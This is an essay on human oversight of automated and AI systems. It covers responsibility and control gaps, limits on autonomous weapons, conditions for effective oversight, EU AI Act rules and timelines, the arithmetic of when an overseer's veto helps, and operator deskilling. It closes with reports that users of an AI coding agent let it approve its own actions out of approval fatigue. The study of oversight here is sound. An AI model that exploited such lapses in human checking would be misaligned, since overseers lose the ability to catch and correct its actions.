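Veluwenkamp gives another argument for this division of labour. Utilitarians think that all moral reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If a lower dose would spare a patient pain, that is as much a reason for Ines as for Ana or the director. We therefore can't tell which of them is responsible from the fact that the system responds to this reason. Defenders of the theory could deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, or go back to tracking motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp thinks the most plausible option is to let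 the tracing condition alone settle who is responsible.

But then responsibility goes to whoever understands the system, which seems to reward ignorance. A director could avoid answering for the dosing system by never learning about it. The tracing condition prevents this only because it also covers people who are *in a position* to understand. The director could have asked Ines for a list of known errors, and that should be enough. Ana's case is harder because she could have understood the system only after years of study. Almost anyone could do the same, so if that counted, the condition would exclude almost no one.

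### Control gaps without responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps can't exist. A gap is by definition a case where blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and people can have a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself.

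They also explain why so many people believe in gaps. People often assume that a bad outcome calls for blame when it was only an accident. They also overlook those who are indirectly to blame, such as engineers whose carelessness years earlier led to a crash. And they reason that a human soldier who did what the weapon did would be a war criminal, so the same amount of blame must be due when a machine does it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a young child is a better comparison, because nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler knocks a vase off a shelf.

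This refutes the claim that blame can be fitting when there is nobody to blame. It is less of a problem for Sparrow, whose case against autonomous weapons requires only that nobody would be responsible for some of the deaths and that just wars require somebody to be. Sparrow could agree that blaming anyone would be a mistake and still oppose using the weapons. We can't always blame someone indirectly either, because sometimes everyone took reasonable care. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are content to call those cases accidents, and most people would say the same about the lifts. They may find this harder to accept when a weapon has killed a family, but their reluctance doesn't show that anyone is to blame.

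Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose the concept of *control gaps* in place of responsibility gaps. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it should have or, for a machine, should imitate. They judge how much it should have by the risk to others. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A sober driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may not have one, since driving always carries some risk that people accept. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for humans.

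The idea of a control gap fits Ana's ward better than that of a responsibility gap, because a control gap can exist before anything goes wrong. The system may have got every dose right on her first night, in which case there was no error to blame anyone for. But the risk was already too high, and somebody should have reduced it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks assign that duty to the people who design, build, regulate and set up such systems. If these people leave the gap open, they are directly to blame for doing so and indirectly to blame for any resulting harm, while an operator who couldn't overcome the problem may have an excuse.

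They describe four ways to close a control gap, and each has a version on the ward:

- Turn the machine into a full moral agent, which isn't an option for the dosing system.
- Give meaningful control to people who understand the machine, for example by having a pharmacist hold the override.
- Build in safety barriers, such as a maximum dose that the machine can't exceed.
- Restrict where the machine operates, perhaps to wards that don't use the most dangerous drugs.

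Only the pharmacist has to be skilled at the time of the dose. The barriers and restrictions reduce how much control anyone on duty needs, because someone skilled has already done part of the work.

### Answering for the decision to use a machine

Porter, by contrast, accepts that people sometimes lack control over what a machine does. One of Porter's examples is a robot that helps elderly people stand up in a well-run care home. Specialists in ageing helped develop it, and it adapts to each resident. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while someone is mowing the lawn outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, injuring his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this or could have stopped it.

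Porter argues that the injury is still attributable to the people who decided to delegate to the robot, including those who designed and approved it and those who chose to use it in the home. On this view, delegating is an exception to the rule that responsibility requires control and knowledge. But "attributable" means only that the harm is a proper basis for judging these people morally. They are also to blame if they were negligent, left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or imposed the risk for a purpose that didn't justify it. The home's manager wanted to help residents and spare the staff heavy lifting, which may well have justified a small risk. The same risk would be harder to justify for a robot meant only to entertain visitors.

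Porter therefore doesn't have to claim that anyone controlled the effect of a lawnmower on a robot. But competence still matters when people judge whether a purpose justifies a risk, because they need some idea of how big the risk is. The home's manager needs to know how often the robot has hurt people in tests and whether those tests resembled a noisy room with Tom in it, but doesn't need to understand the robot's software.

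Calderonio (2025) argues in *The Start Button Problem* that delegating to a program transfers no responsibility. Calderonio imagines a factory that builds cars automatically after someone presses a start button. When a person delegates to another person, the delegate accepts the task and becomes responsible for doing it. A program can neither accept nor refuse, so pressing the button only activates it. Sparrow's commander is therefore still open to blame, because he chose to switch on an autonomous weapon and could foresee that it might make mistakes. The comparison with grown-up children also fails, because a machine, unlike a grown-up child, always needs a person to start it.

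Calderonio is right that a machine can't relieve anyone of responsibility by accepting a task, but it doesn't follow that whoever presses the button has the control that blame requires. John started a treadmill by pressing what he took for a light switch. Nothing would have happened without him either, yet he seems blameless. The difference is that the commander knows roughly what he is starting. Calderonio also concedes that if a part is missing one day and the factory's robots redesign the car to get round the problem, it may be too much to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for the result.

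The hospital could have Ana press a start button every evening before the machine began its round. This would put her in a moral crumple zone, because she would be easy to blame as the last person to touch the system but would have no more control over the doses than before.

Miller thinks several people usually share the responsibility. In one of Miller's examples, a soldier sees a man digging by a road and suspects he is planting a bomb. A drone sends back video, analysts confirm the soldier's suspicion, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They all rely on one another to achieve a shared end, and Miller holds each of them individually responsible for the man's death, jointly with the others. The same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons. Politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust deaths it causes.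 Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew it was unpredictable share that responsibility.

Miller adds that institutions can close remaining gaps by redesigning people's roles, since a new role can create duties that nobody had before. The hospital tried this with Ana, and Miller's account of control explains why it didn't work. A new role closes a gap only if the person filling it has effective control. That person must know what the technology is for and be technically competent to use it, and designers must have built it so that a trained person *can* be competent.

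### Can people control a machine they can't recall?

Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after launch and finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. Wood (2026) argues that people can control even these weapons by setting limits on them in advance.

Wood describes a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or tractors. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night when farmers are in bed and enemy tanks are still in the fields. The commander can also program it to deactivate after an hour, or to attack only when all its sensors agree. Other limits are physical, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in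 which the machine applies them. In Wood's view, control requires people only in the policy loop.

Limits of this kind could help the political leader whose drones have no shut-down button. A limit on where the drones can fly, unlike a vote to ground the fleet, is in force before they take off.

Wood also uses a thermostat to argue against the tracking condition. A man sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit (about 22 Celsius), and it turns the heating and cooling on and off. He controls it even though it doesn't respond to any moral reasons. He then gets a smarter one, which learns to keep the room *feeling* like 72 degrees to him. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and the cold could make a visiting colleague with a medical condition ill. Wood thinks the man still controls the thermostat, even if he can change the setting only early in the morning.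 He has simply forgotten to consider his colleague.

Whether that is right depends on what the owner is supposed to control. He controls how warm the room feels to *him*, but to control whether his colleague gets cold, he must know, while he can still change the setting, that the thermostat responds to sweaters. If nobody has told him, the colleague's illness is much less like an ordinary case of forgetfulness.

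Another of Wood's examples has the same difficulty. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control very badly. This is the sort of control Ana has over her button. But Wood also says that merely deploying a system isn't enough for meaningful control, and that "competence is key". The person has to know the system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects, and to set limits that narrow the possible outcomes. A blind shooter can't foresee where the bullets will land, so by this stricter standard he doesn't have meaningful control. The stricter standard is more useful because the control other people care about is control over where the bullets land.

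Wood excludes machines that keep learning after deployment, and Miller suggests preventing a weapon from learning during a mission. Both are sensible precautions, but they answer Matthias by ruling out the machines he was worried about. The lifts have to keep learning or they won't cope when a conference fills the 34th floor for a week. Limits set in advance, such as a five-minute maximum wait, can still help if they hold regardless of what the machine learns.

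### Extending and offloading one's will

Wood thinks the important question is whether a machine extends a person's will, by carrying out what the person has decided, or whether the person offloads their will onto the machine, by going along with its instructions.

A fully autonomous weapon can leave more of the decision to a person than a program that only gives advice. Before launching the weapon, a commander has to think about which targets to attack, who else might be nearby and which limits to set. An officer who approves targets from a computer's list gets involved after the computer has proposed them. Wood thinks that design and training make a big difference, and doesn't say that all such programs work this way.

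The same machine can carry out a person's judgement or replace it, depending on how the person uses it. A pharmacist who checks the suggested dose against the chart is using the dosing system to carry out her own judgement. If she approves whatever the screen suggests, she has offloaded her judgement to the system.

Wood goes too far in saying that people who simply defer to a machine stop acting as agents. A patient who lets her surgeon choose the type of artificial hip is still an agent, and a sensible one if she chose the surgeon well. Deferring to a machine can also be sensible when the person has good grounds for trusting it and knows roughly when to stop deferring. That takes second-order competence, and the fact that the screen is usually right isn't enough to give Ana that competence.

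### What skill does it take to set the limits?

The person who sets the limits doesn't need to be able to do the task. A commander can restrict the anti-tank weapon without being able to recognise a tank by its vibrations, but has to know what the weapon misclassifies as tanks, where those things are likely to be, and how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

Some of this knowledge is about the place where the weapon is used. Launching at night is a good precaution for much of the year, but at harvest time farmers often work long after dark in large, loud machines. A commander who understood the weapon perfectly but knew nothing about farming could launch it on a harvest night without realizing that farmers might be in the fields.

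On Ana's ward, the chief pharmacist could stop the system from releasing more than 20 milligrams of a particular drug. If the right dose in bed 4 was 10 milligrams and the system scheduled 40, the limit would have prevented the overdose without Ana doing anything. The limit wouldn't have protected a patient with weak kidneys who needed 2 milligrams and got 10. The pharmacist could foresee that too, and make the limit depend on each patient's kidney results. Each refinement requires some knowledge of pharmacology, but the pharmacist can work on it in the afternoon, ask colleagues, and test it on old charts.

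The director couldn't write such a rule but could find someone who can, and ask a second pharmacist to test it on last year's doses. The director would also have to make sure somebody reviews the rule, because a limit that was safe in January may be dangerous in June if the hospital has switched to a stronger version of the drug.

Even a good limit leaves some decisions to the night shift. Suppose again that the system releases 1,000 doses and 20 are wrong. If 12 of the wrong doses are above the limit, the limit blocks those 12 and lets the other 8 through. It also blocks the right doses for, say, 5 patients who need more than 20 milligrams. This is much better than Ana's guesses, which stopped 1 wrong dose and 49 right ones. But 17 patients are waiting for their medicine, and someone has to work out which 5 should get the dose on the screen.

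## What must a human overseer be able to do?

Whoever sorts out those 17 delayed doses is doing what lawyers and engineers call human oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define it as supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. They assume that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and work out what a person needs in order to do that.

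### Four conditions for effective oversight

On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it.
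- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

How much of each an overseer needs depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, but the overseer of a program that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its advice. A stop button that doesn't work gives the overseer no causal power. An overseer who is severely short of sleep lacks self-control, and so does one whose job is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Someone who hits the button by reflex as a robot arm swings towards a worker still counts as self-controlled.

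Real oversight schemes have failed to meet several of these conditions. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), published by the body that supervises data protection in EU institutions, collects examples. In 2020 England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust pupils' grades, and its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts severe violence by partners. Australian welfare staff could in theory override the automated debt notices of the "Robodebt" scheme, and understood them well enough to do so. But management targets rewarded them for issuing many notices rather than accurate ones, so their intentions no longer fitted the job.

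Ana has a working button, self-control and good intentions, so she fails only on epistemic access.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because being competent at a task means, roughly, knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. They add that an incompetent overseer is unlikely to be effective, if such a person can be effective at all. Training can help with all four conditions. Expertise in the task mainly improves epistemic access (an experienced doctor is more likely to notice a wrong diagnosis), but it can also add causal power.

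Leaving competence out of the conditions makes sense for a single decision. Suppose the pharmacist phones at midnight and tells Ana that the dose in bed 4 is four times too high. Ana now meets all four conditions for that dose without knowing any pharmacology. But nobody phones about the next dose, and the hospital can rely on her night after night only if she has competence to draw on, whether her own skill at recognising bad doses or someone else's, through an arrangement that reliably tells her about them.

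Sterz and colleagues also think the first three conditions are what moral responsibility requires, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If they are right, a hospital that wants to make Ana responsible for catching bad doses has to give her a way of knowing which doses are bad, not just put the task in her job description.

### Matching responsibility to ability

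Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, try to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into properties that engineers can design for. One of these properties is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They adopt a rule from an earlier model by Flemisch and colleagues, which one can write as:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

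People should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. They exert control when they have enough of both ability and authority, and those who exert more control carry more of the responsibility. Machines can have ability and authority too, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reserve responsibility for humans. An engineer, a manager, a user or some other person therefore has to answer for whatever authority the machine has.

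An overseer needs the skill to see what state the system is in, analyse the information, decide and act, as well as the tools and time to do so. A driver can't steer a car that has no steering wheel, and can do little if the car's warning of danger comes at the last second. A manager may have the final say over whom to hire but merely sign off on the software's recommendations. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that such final authority isn't enough to let people act on their responsibility.

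The hospital broke the rule by giving Ana authority that far exceeded her ability and making her responsible for using it well. It could fix this by raising her ability through training or an on-screen warning, or by limiting her authority and responsibility to what she can already do, such as holding any dose more than double the previous day's and ringing the pharmacist. Authority, ability and responsibility are well matched in robotic surgery. According to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025), most surgical robots directly obey a surgeon who can override them at any moment. The surgeon has authority over the operation, is responsible for it, and has trained for years to perform it.

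People also need to know who is in control. Flemisch's model covers the case where a driver believes the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, so neither steers, even though both may be able to.

However, the rule sets only upper limits, so a hospital in which nobody had any ability, authority or responsibility would satisfy it. Somebody must also make sure that the people on duty together have enough ability for the risk they face, and the four conditions are a better guide to that.

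The rule and the four conditions work much better for deciding who should get which duties before anything has gone wrong than for judging blame afterwards. Both would wrongly excuse the impostor with the forged medical degree, because neither covers his earlier choices.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act divides the job of making oversight work between the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the Act, developers must supply a system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

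- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues match the last two items to causal power and self-control, and the items on understanding and interpretation to epistemic access. The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions. They also point out that the list includes understanding a system's output but not its input. That omission matters when a doctor types in the wrong weight, because the dose may look normal for the weight on the screen.

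"Enables" is a fairly weak word, because a developer could supply a chart that any pharmacist can read and the hospital could still assign Ana to check it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the support they need. Ana's appointment would fail that test, at least if her job is to recognise wrong doses.

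But the article doesn't explain how much competence is necessary. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. Such a chart would show that Ana has authority over the doses on her ward at night, but not whether she can read them.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

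European data-protection law restricts important decisions that a machine makes on its own. Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid these restrictions by having someone rubber-stamp the decisions. For the human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer lacks that competence, the law may treat the decision as if no human had taken part. The law firm DLA Piper thinks that the AI Act and data-protection law are converging on the same practical expectations.

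The *TechDispatch*, which doesn't offer a legal interpretation, is more specific about training. Overseers should learn how the system works, see examples of its failures, and practise the steps for taking back control. They should also know which kind of mistake to watch for most closely. For tasks with no objectively right answer, such as judging whether a comment is abusive, they need criteria for what counts as a good decision.

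The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires the interface between people and weapons to be readily understandable to *trained* operators. It asks engineers to design for a user who is already skilled, and other parts of the directive cover training. An interface could meet this requirement even if Ana couldn't understand it, but one that only a specialist could eventually work out would not.

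The training an operator needs depends on their role. Calvert describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for controlling weapons. People can confine a weapon to limits set in advance, decide every critical event themselves, or watch the weapon throughout and intervene when necessary. Setting limits requires foreseeing what the weapon will encounter. Someone good at that may still be bad at recognising trouble in time, which is the skill needed to watch a weapon.

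As of December 2026, the AI Act's oversight rules for high-risk systems didn't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. That law, which appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone. The new dates are:

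| Type of high-risk system | Oversight rules apply from | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 | The town's housing software |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 | Ana's dosing system |

The council has longer, until August 2030, if the town's software was on the market before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly.

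One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would help companies comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on how developers manage quality.

The same amendment softened the Act's more general requirement that organisations ensure staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems will still have to have the necessary competence once Article 26 applies.

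### When does a veto reduce errors?

Some simple arithmetic gives "necessary competence" a more exact meaning. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that software decides whether people qualify for a benefit. Each answer is yes or no, and an overseer can reverse it. Let p be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong. Let h be the chance that the overseer reverses a wrong decision, and f the chance that she reverses a right one. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is:

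p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

The first part is the wrong decisions she missed, and the second is the right decisions she spoiled. Without her, the share would be p. Her review therefore helps only if:

h/f > (1 − p)/p

The left side measures how discerning she is, meaning how many times more likely she is to reverse a wrong decision than a right one. The right side is the number of right decisions the software makes for every wrong one.

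If the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, an overseer reduces errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. An overseer who reverses 30 per cent of decisions at random raises the error rate from 10 to 34 per cent. One who reverses 90 per cent of wrong decisions and 2 per cent of right ones lowers it from 10 to 2.8 per cent.

Now suppose the developer improves the software until it is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The same skilled overseer now raises the error rate to about 2.1 per cent. In 1,000 decisions she catches nine of the ten wrong ones, but she also reverses about 20 of the 990 right ones. Fewer than a third of her reversals are now correct, because there are far fewer mistakes for her to find.

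| Software's error rate | How discerning an overseer must be (h/f) | Errors per 1,000 without review | With random reversals | With the skilled overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 9 | 100 | 340 | 28 |
| 5% | More than 19 | 50 | 320 | 24 |
| 2% | More than 49 | 20 | 308 | 22 |
| 1% | More than 99 | 10 | 304 | 21 |

A more accurate system needs a more discerning overseer. If a system gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong, even an overseer who corrects every error does harm overall if she also reverses more than about one in 100 of the right decisions.

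The same test can be applied to the earlier figures for Ana's ward, where 20 of 1,000 doses were wrong, if we count a cancelled correct dose as an error and assume that cancelling a wrong dose corrects it. The pharmacist is about 88 times as likely to cancel a wrong dose as a correct one, and reduces the errors from 20 to 12. The nurse is only five times as likely, and raises the errors to 108. But if the machine improved until only 10 doses in 1,000 were wrong, and the pharmacist's rates stayed the same, even the pharmacist would raise the errors, from 10 to about 11.

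These results count against Faas and colleagues' suggestion that an overseer's limited knowledge may matter less when the aim is only to improve performance. In their drone experiment, people with no meaningful choice also felt less knowledgeable. Faas and colleagues recommend giving overseers real choices and help with understanding the situation when the aim is to prevent ethically bad outcomes. But an overseer who knows too little can also easily make performance worse, and this becomes more likely as the system improves.

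The arithmetic assumes that h and f stay the same as the software improves, but they may not. An improved system might make only subtle mistakes that hardly anyone can see, or only bizarre ones, such as a dose a hundred times too high, that even Ana would question.

It also assumes that the overseer reviews everything. Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting which outputs a person should review. Suppose the improved software flags 50 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, including eight of the ten wrong ones. The flagged group contains only about five right decisions for each wrong one, so the skilled overseer is easily discerning enough to review it. If her rates are the same for this group, between three and four errors remain, compared with ten without her and 21 if she reviews everything. This works only if the software is good at identifying doubtful cases, because any wrong decisions it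 doesn't flag, like the two in this example, go through without review.

Organisations could measure h and f before appointing anyone by giving candidates old decisions for which experts already know the right answer. They would need many cases. Someone who wrongly reverses 2 per cent of right decisions would still leave all 50 in a set of 50 alone more than a third of the time, so a candidate who does this has shown very little. To be fairly confident that a candidate's rate is below 1 per cent, an organisation would need to see about 300 right decisions without a single wrong reversal.

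### Why a weak judge may still need a stop button

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally, but one is often much worse than the other. The *TechDispatch* contrasts a bank that wrongly flags a customer's payment as fraud, which annoys the customer, with a hospital that misses a breast cancer, which may kill the patient.

Let L be the cost of letting a wrong decision stand, and K the cost of reversing a right one. Review is now worthwhile if:

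h/f > (1 − p)/p × K/L

If the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a needless reversal, an overseer needs to be only about five times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, rather than 99 times. The skilled overseer from the benefits office, at 45 times, is then well worth having. She still doubles the number of errors, but most of the errors she adds do relatively little harm. If needless reversals do more harm than missed errors, as they might when each one cuts off a family's income, the ratio has to be above 99.

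An overseer with poor judgement can still be worth giving a stop button, because needless stops often cost little. Suppose that in one shift out of every 1,000, a factory robot will swing into a worker unless someone stops it. An injury costs very roughly £200,000, and a needless stop costs £500 in lost production. A new employee presses the button on 60 per cent of the dangerous shifts and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Over 1,000 shifts, this poor judgement causes about 100 needless stops, which cost £50,000, but the injuries the employee prevents would have cost £120,000 on average. The factory should therefore give the employee the button, while also looking for someone with better judgement.

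The employee still needs some judgement. A person who pressed the button at random on 10 per cent of shifts would cause the same £50,000 of needless stops but prevent only £20,000 worth of injuries. Random stopping saves money only when a machine is so dangerous that its owners should switch it off altogether.

For a stop to do little harm, there must also be a safe state to stop in and someone who can restart the machine. Ana's button demands more of her, because it cancels the scheduled dose and she must then enter another. The hospital could replace it with one that holds the dose and pages the pharmacist. If the drug can safely wait half an hour, a false alarm would do little harm, and Ana could use the button well by following a simple rule about sudden increases. If the patient needs the drug at once, holding the dose could be as dangerous as giving the wrong one, and the ward would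 need somebody who can read the chart.

With the new button, the hospital could fairly make Ana responsible for holding any dose that breaks the rule, but not for the patient with weak kidneys whose dose is the same as yesterday's but five times too high.

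## Do human overseers have the skill, and do they keep it?

The patient with weak kidneys needs an overseer who can read a dosing chart, so suppose the hospital replaces Ana with a pharmacist. In the earlier figures, a pharmacist caught 18 of every 20 wrong doses. But pharmacists build that skill by calculating doses, and the machine now does that work. The new pharmacist will spend her nights checking doses that are nearly always right, and she may slowly lose the skill the hospital hired her for.

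### The ironies of automation

The worry that human overseers lack the skill they need, or lose it, goes back at least to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable. They then leave those operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails.

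Bainbridge explained why an operator who has only been watching will probably take over badly. An experienced operator can bring the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so after years of watching, an experienced operator can become inexperienced again. When he takes over, he may be unable to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from his own correction. Something has probably already gone wrong with the process by then, so he needs more skill than usual.

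Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running the processes by hand, and that later operators would never acquire them. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over within seconds can't do that.

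Experiments have found that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Bainbridge concluded that operators need automatic alarms to detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can copy out a number without taking it in.

As the veto arithmetic showed, a more accurate system needs a more discerning overseer. But if Bainbridge is right, the pharmacist will tend to become less discerning as the machine improves, because they get less practice.

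Governments have often taken the overseer's skill for granted. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm look safe. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. The assumption has survived, at least in the United States. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes a human in the loop as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI.

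### Do pilots forget how to fly?

Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, so they get much less practice flying by hand than short-haul pilots. In *Flying the Needles*, researchers had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, using only raw instrument readings. They grouped the pilots by rank and by whether they flew long-haul or short-haul. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their accuracy better than any other factor, and the long-haul pilots did worse. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul, so the two fleets may have differed in other ways, but lack of practice is the obvious explanation.

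Other evidence suggests that hand-eye skills last fairly well and that thinking skills are more likely to fade. Stephen Casner and his team put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varied the level of automation and introduced failures. According to Inside Science, the pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position, than with handling the controls. The sample is small, but if the finding is right, the pharmacist's ability to spot a wrong dose is at risk, because it is almost entirely a thinking skill.

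In a more recent simulator study, *Effects of the Automation Level on Gaze Behavior*, Mercier, Lefrançois and colleagues had 20 Airbus A320 pilots fly approaches with the autopilot off and a 15-knot crosswind. The pilots sometimes had two of their usual aids, one that showed them how to hold the aircraft and another that controlled its speed. Without either aid, they strayed further from the correct path, and 5 of the 20 had to abandon the landing because the approach was unstable. The average workload they reported rose from 24 with both aids to about 86 with neither.

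These results, which the team presented at a conference in 2022, show how much the aids help, not how much skill the pilots had lost. The same pilots might have found flying without the aids just as hard ten years earlier. But the team also tracked the pilots' eyes and found that those at the controls spent less time looking at the aircraft's path when they had both aids. A pilot who relies on guidance in this way may be slow to notice when it is wrong. The pilots who were only monitoring looked at much the same things at every level of automation, which is mildly encouraging for the use of dedicated overseers.

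### Endoscopists with AI and without it

Doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy are partly overseers. The program marks suspicious spots on a screen, and the doctor has to judge the marks and find anything the program missed. That takes the same skill as doing a colonoscopy without AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured that skill at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

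Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

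This is limited evidence that the doctors lost skill. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which gave them room for more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. In the second period they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations *with* AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so something other than lost skill may have been lowering it in examinations both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

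A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
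|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. But the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23 per cent, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

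Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Perhaps expecting AI's help makes doctors less attentive, and the effect wears off once they have to work without it. That would be reassuring about their long-term skill but not about oversight, because an overseer keeps working alongside the AI and never gets time to recover.

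People who learn with AI from the start might be affected differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues' *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) compared six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI went on to have better quality measures than those who hadn't, but six people are too few to settle the matter. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. At present, there are good reasons to expect some loss of skill in medicine but little firm evidence of how large it is or how long it lasts.

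### Supervising AI agents

People who hand work to AI agents often become overseers without any training. The AI company Anthropic has published a good deal about how people behave when they use its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic's engineers, describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

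In February 2026 Anthropic reported on millions of interactions with its agents. According to a summary in Learn Anthropic's *Measuring agent autonomy*, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, notes that some of them may just have changed a default setting they disliked.

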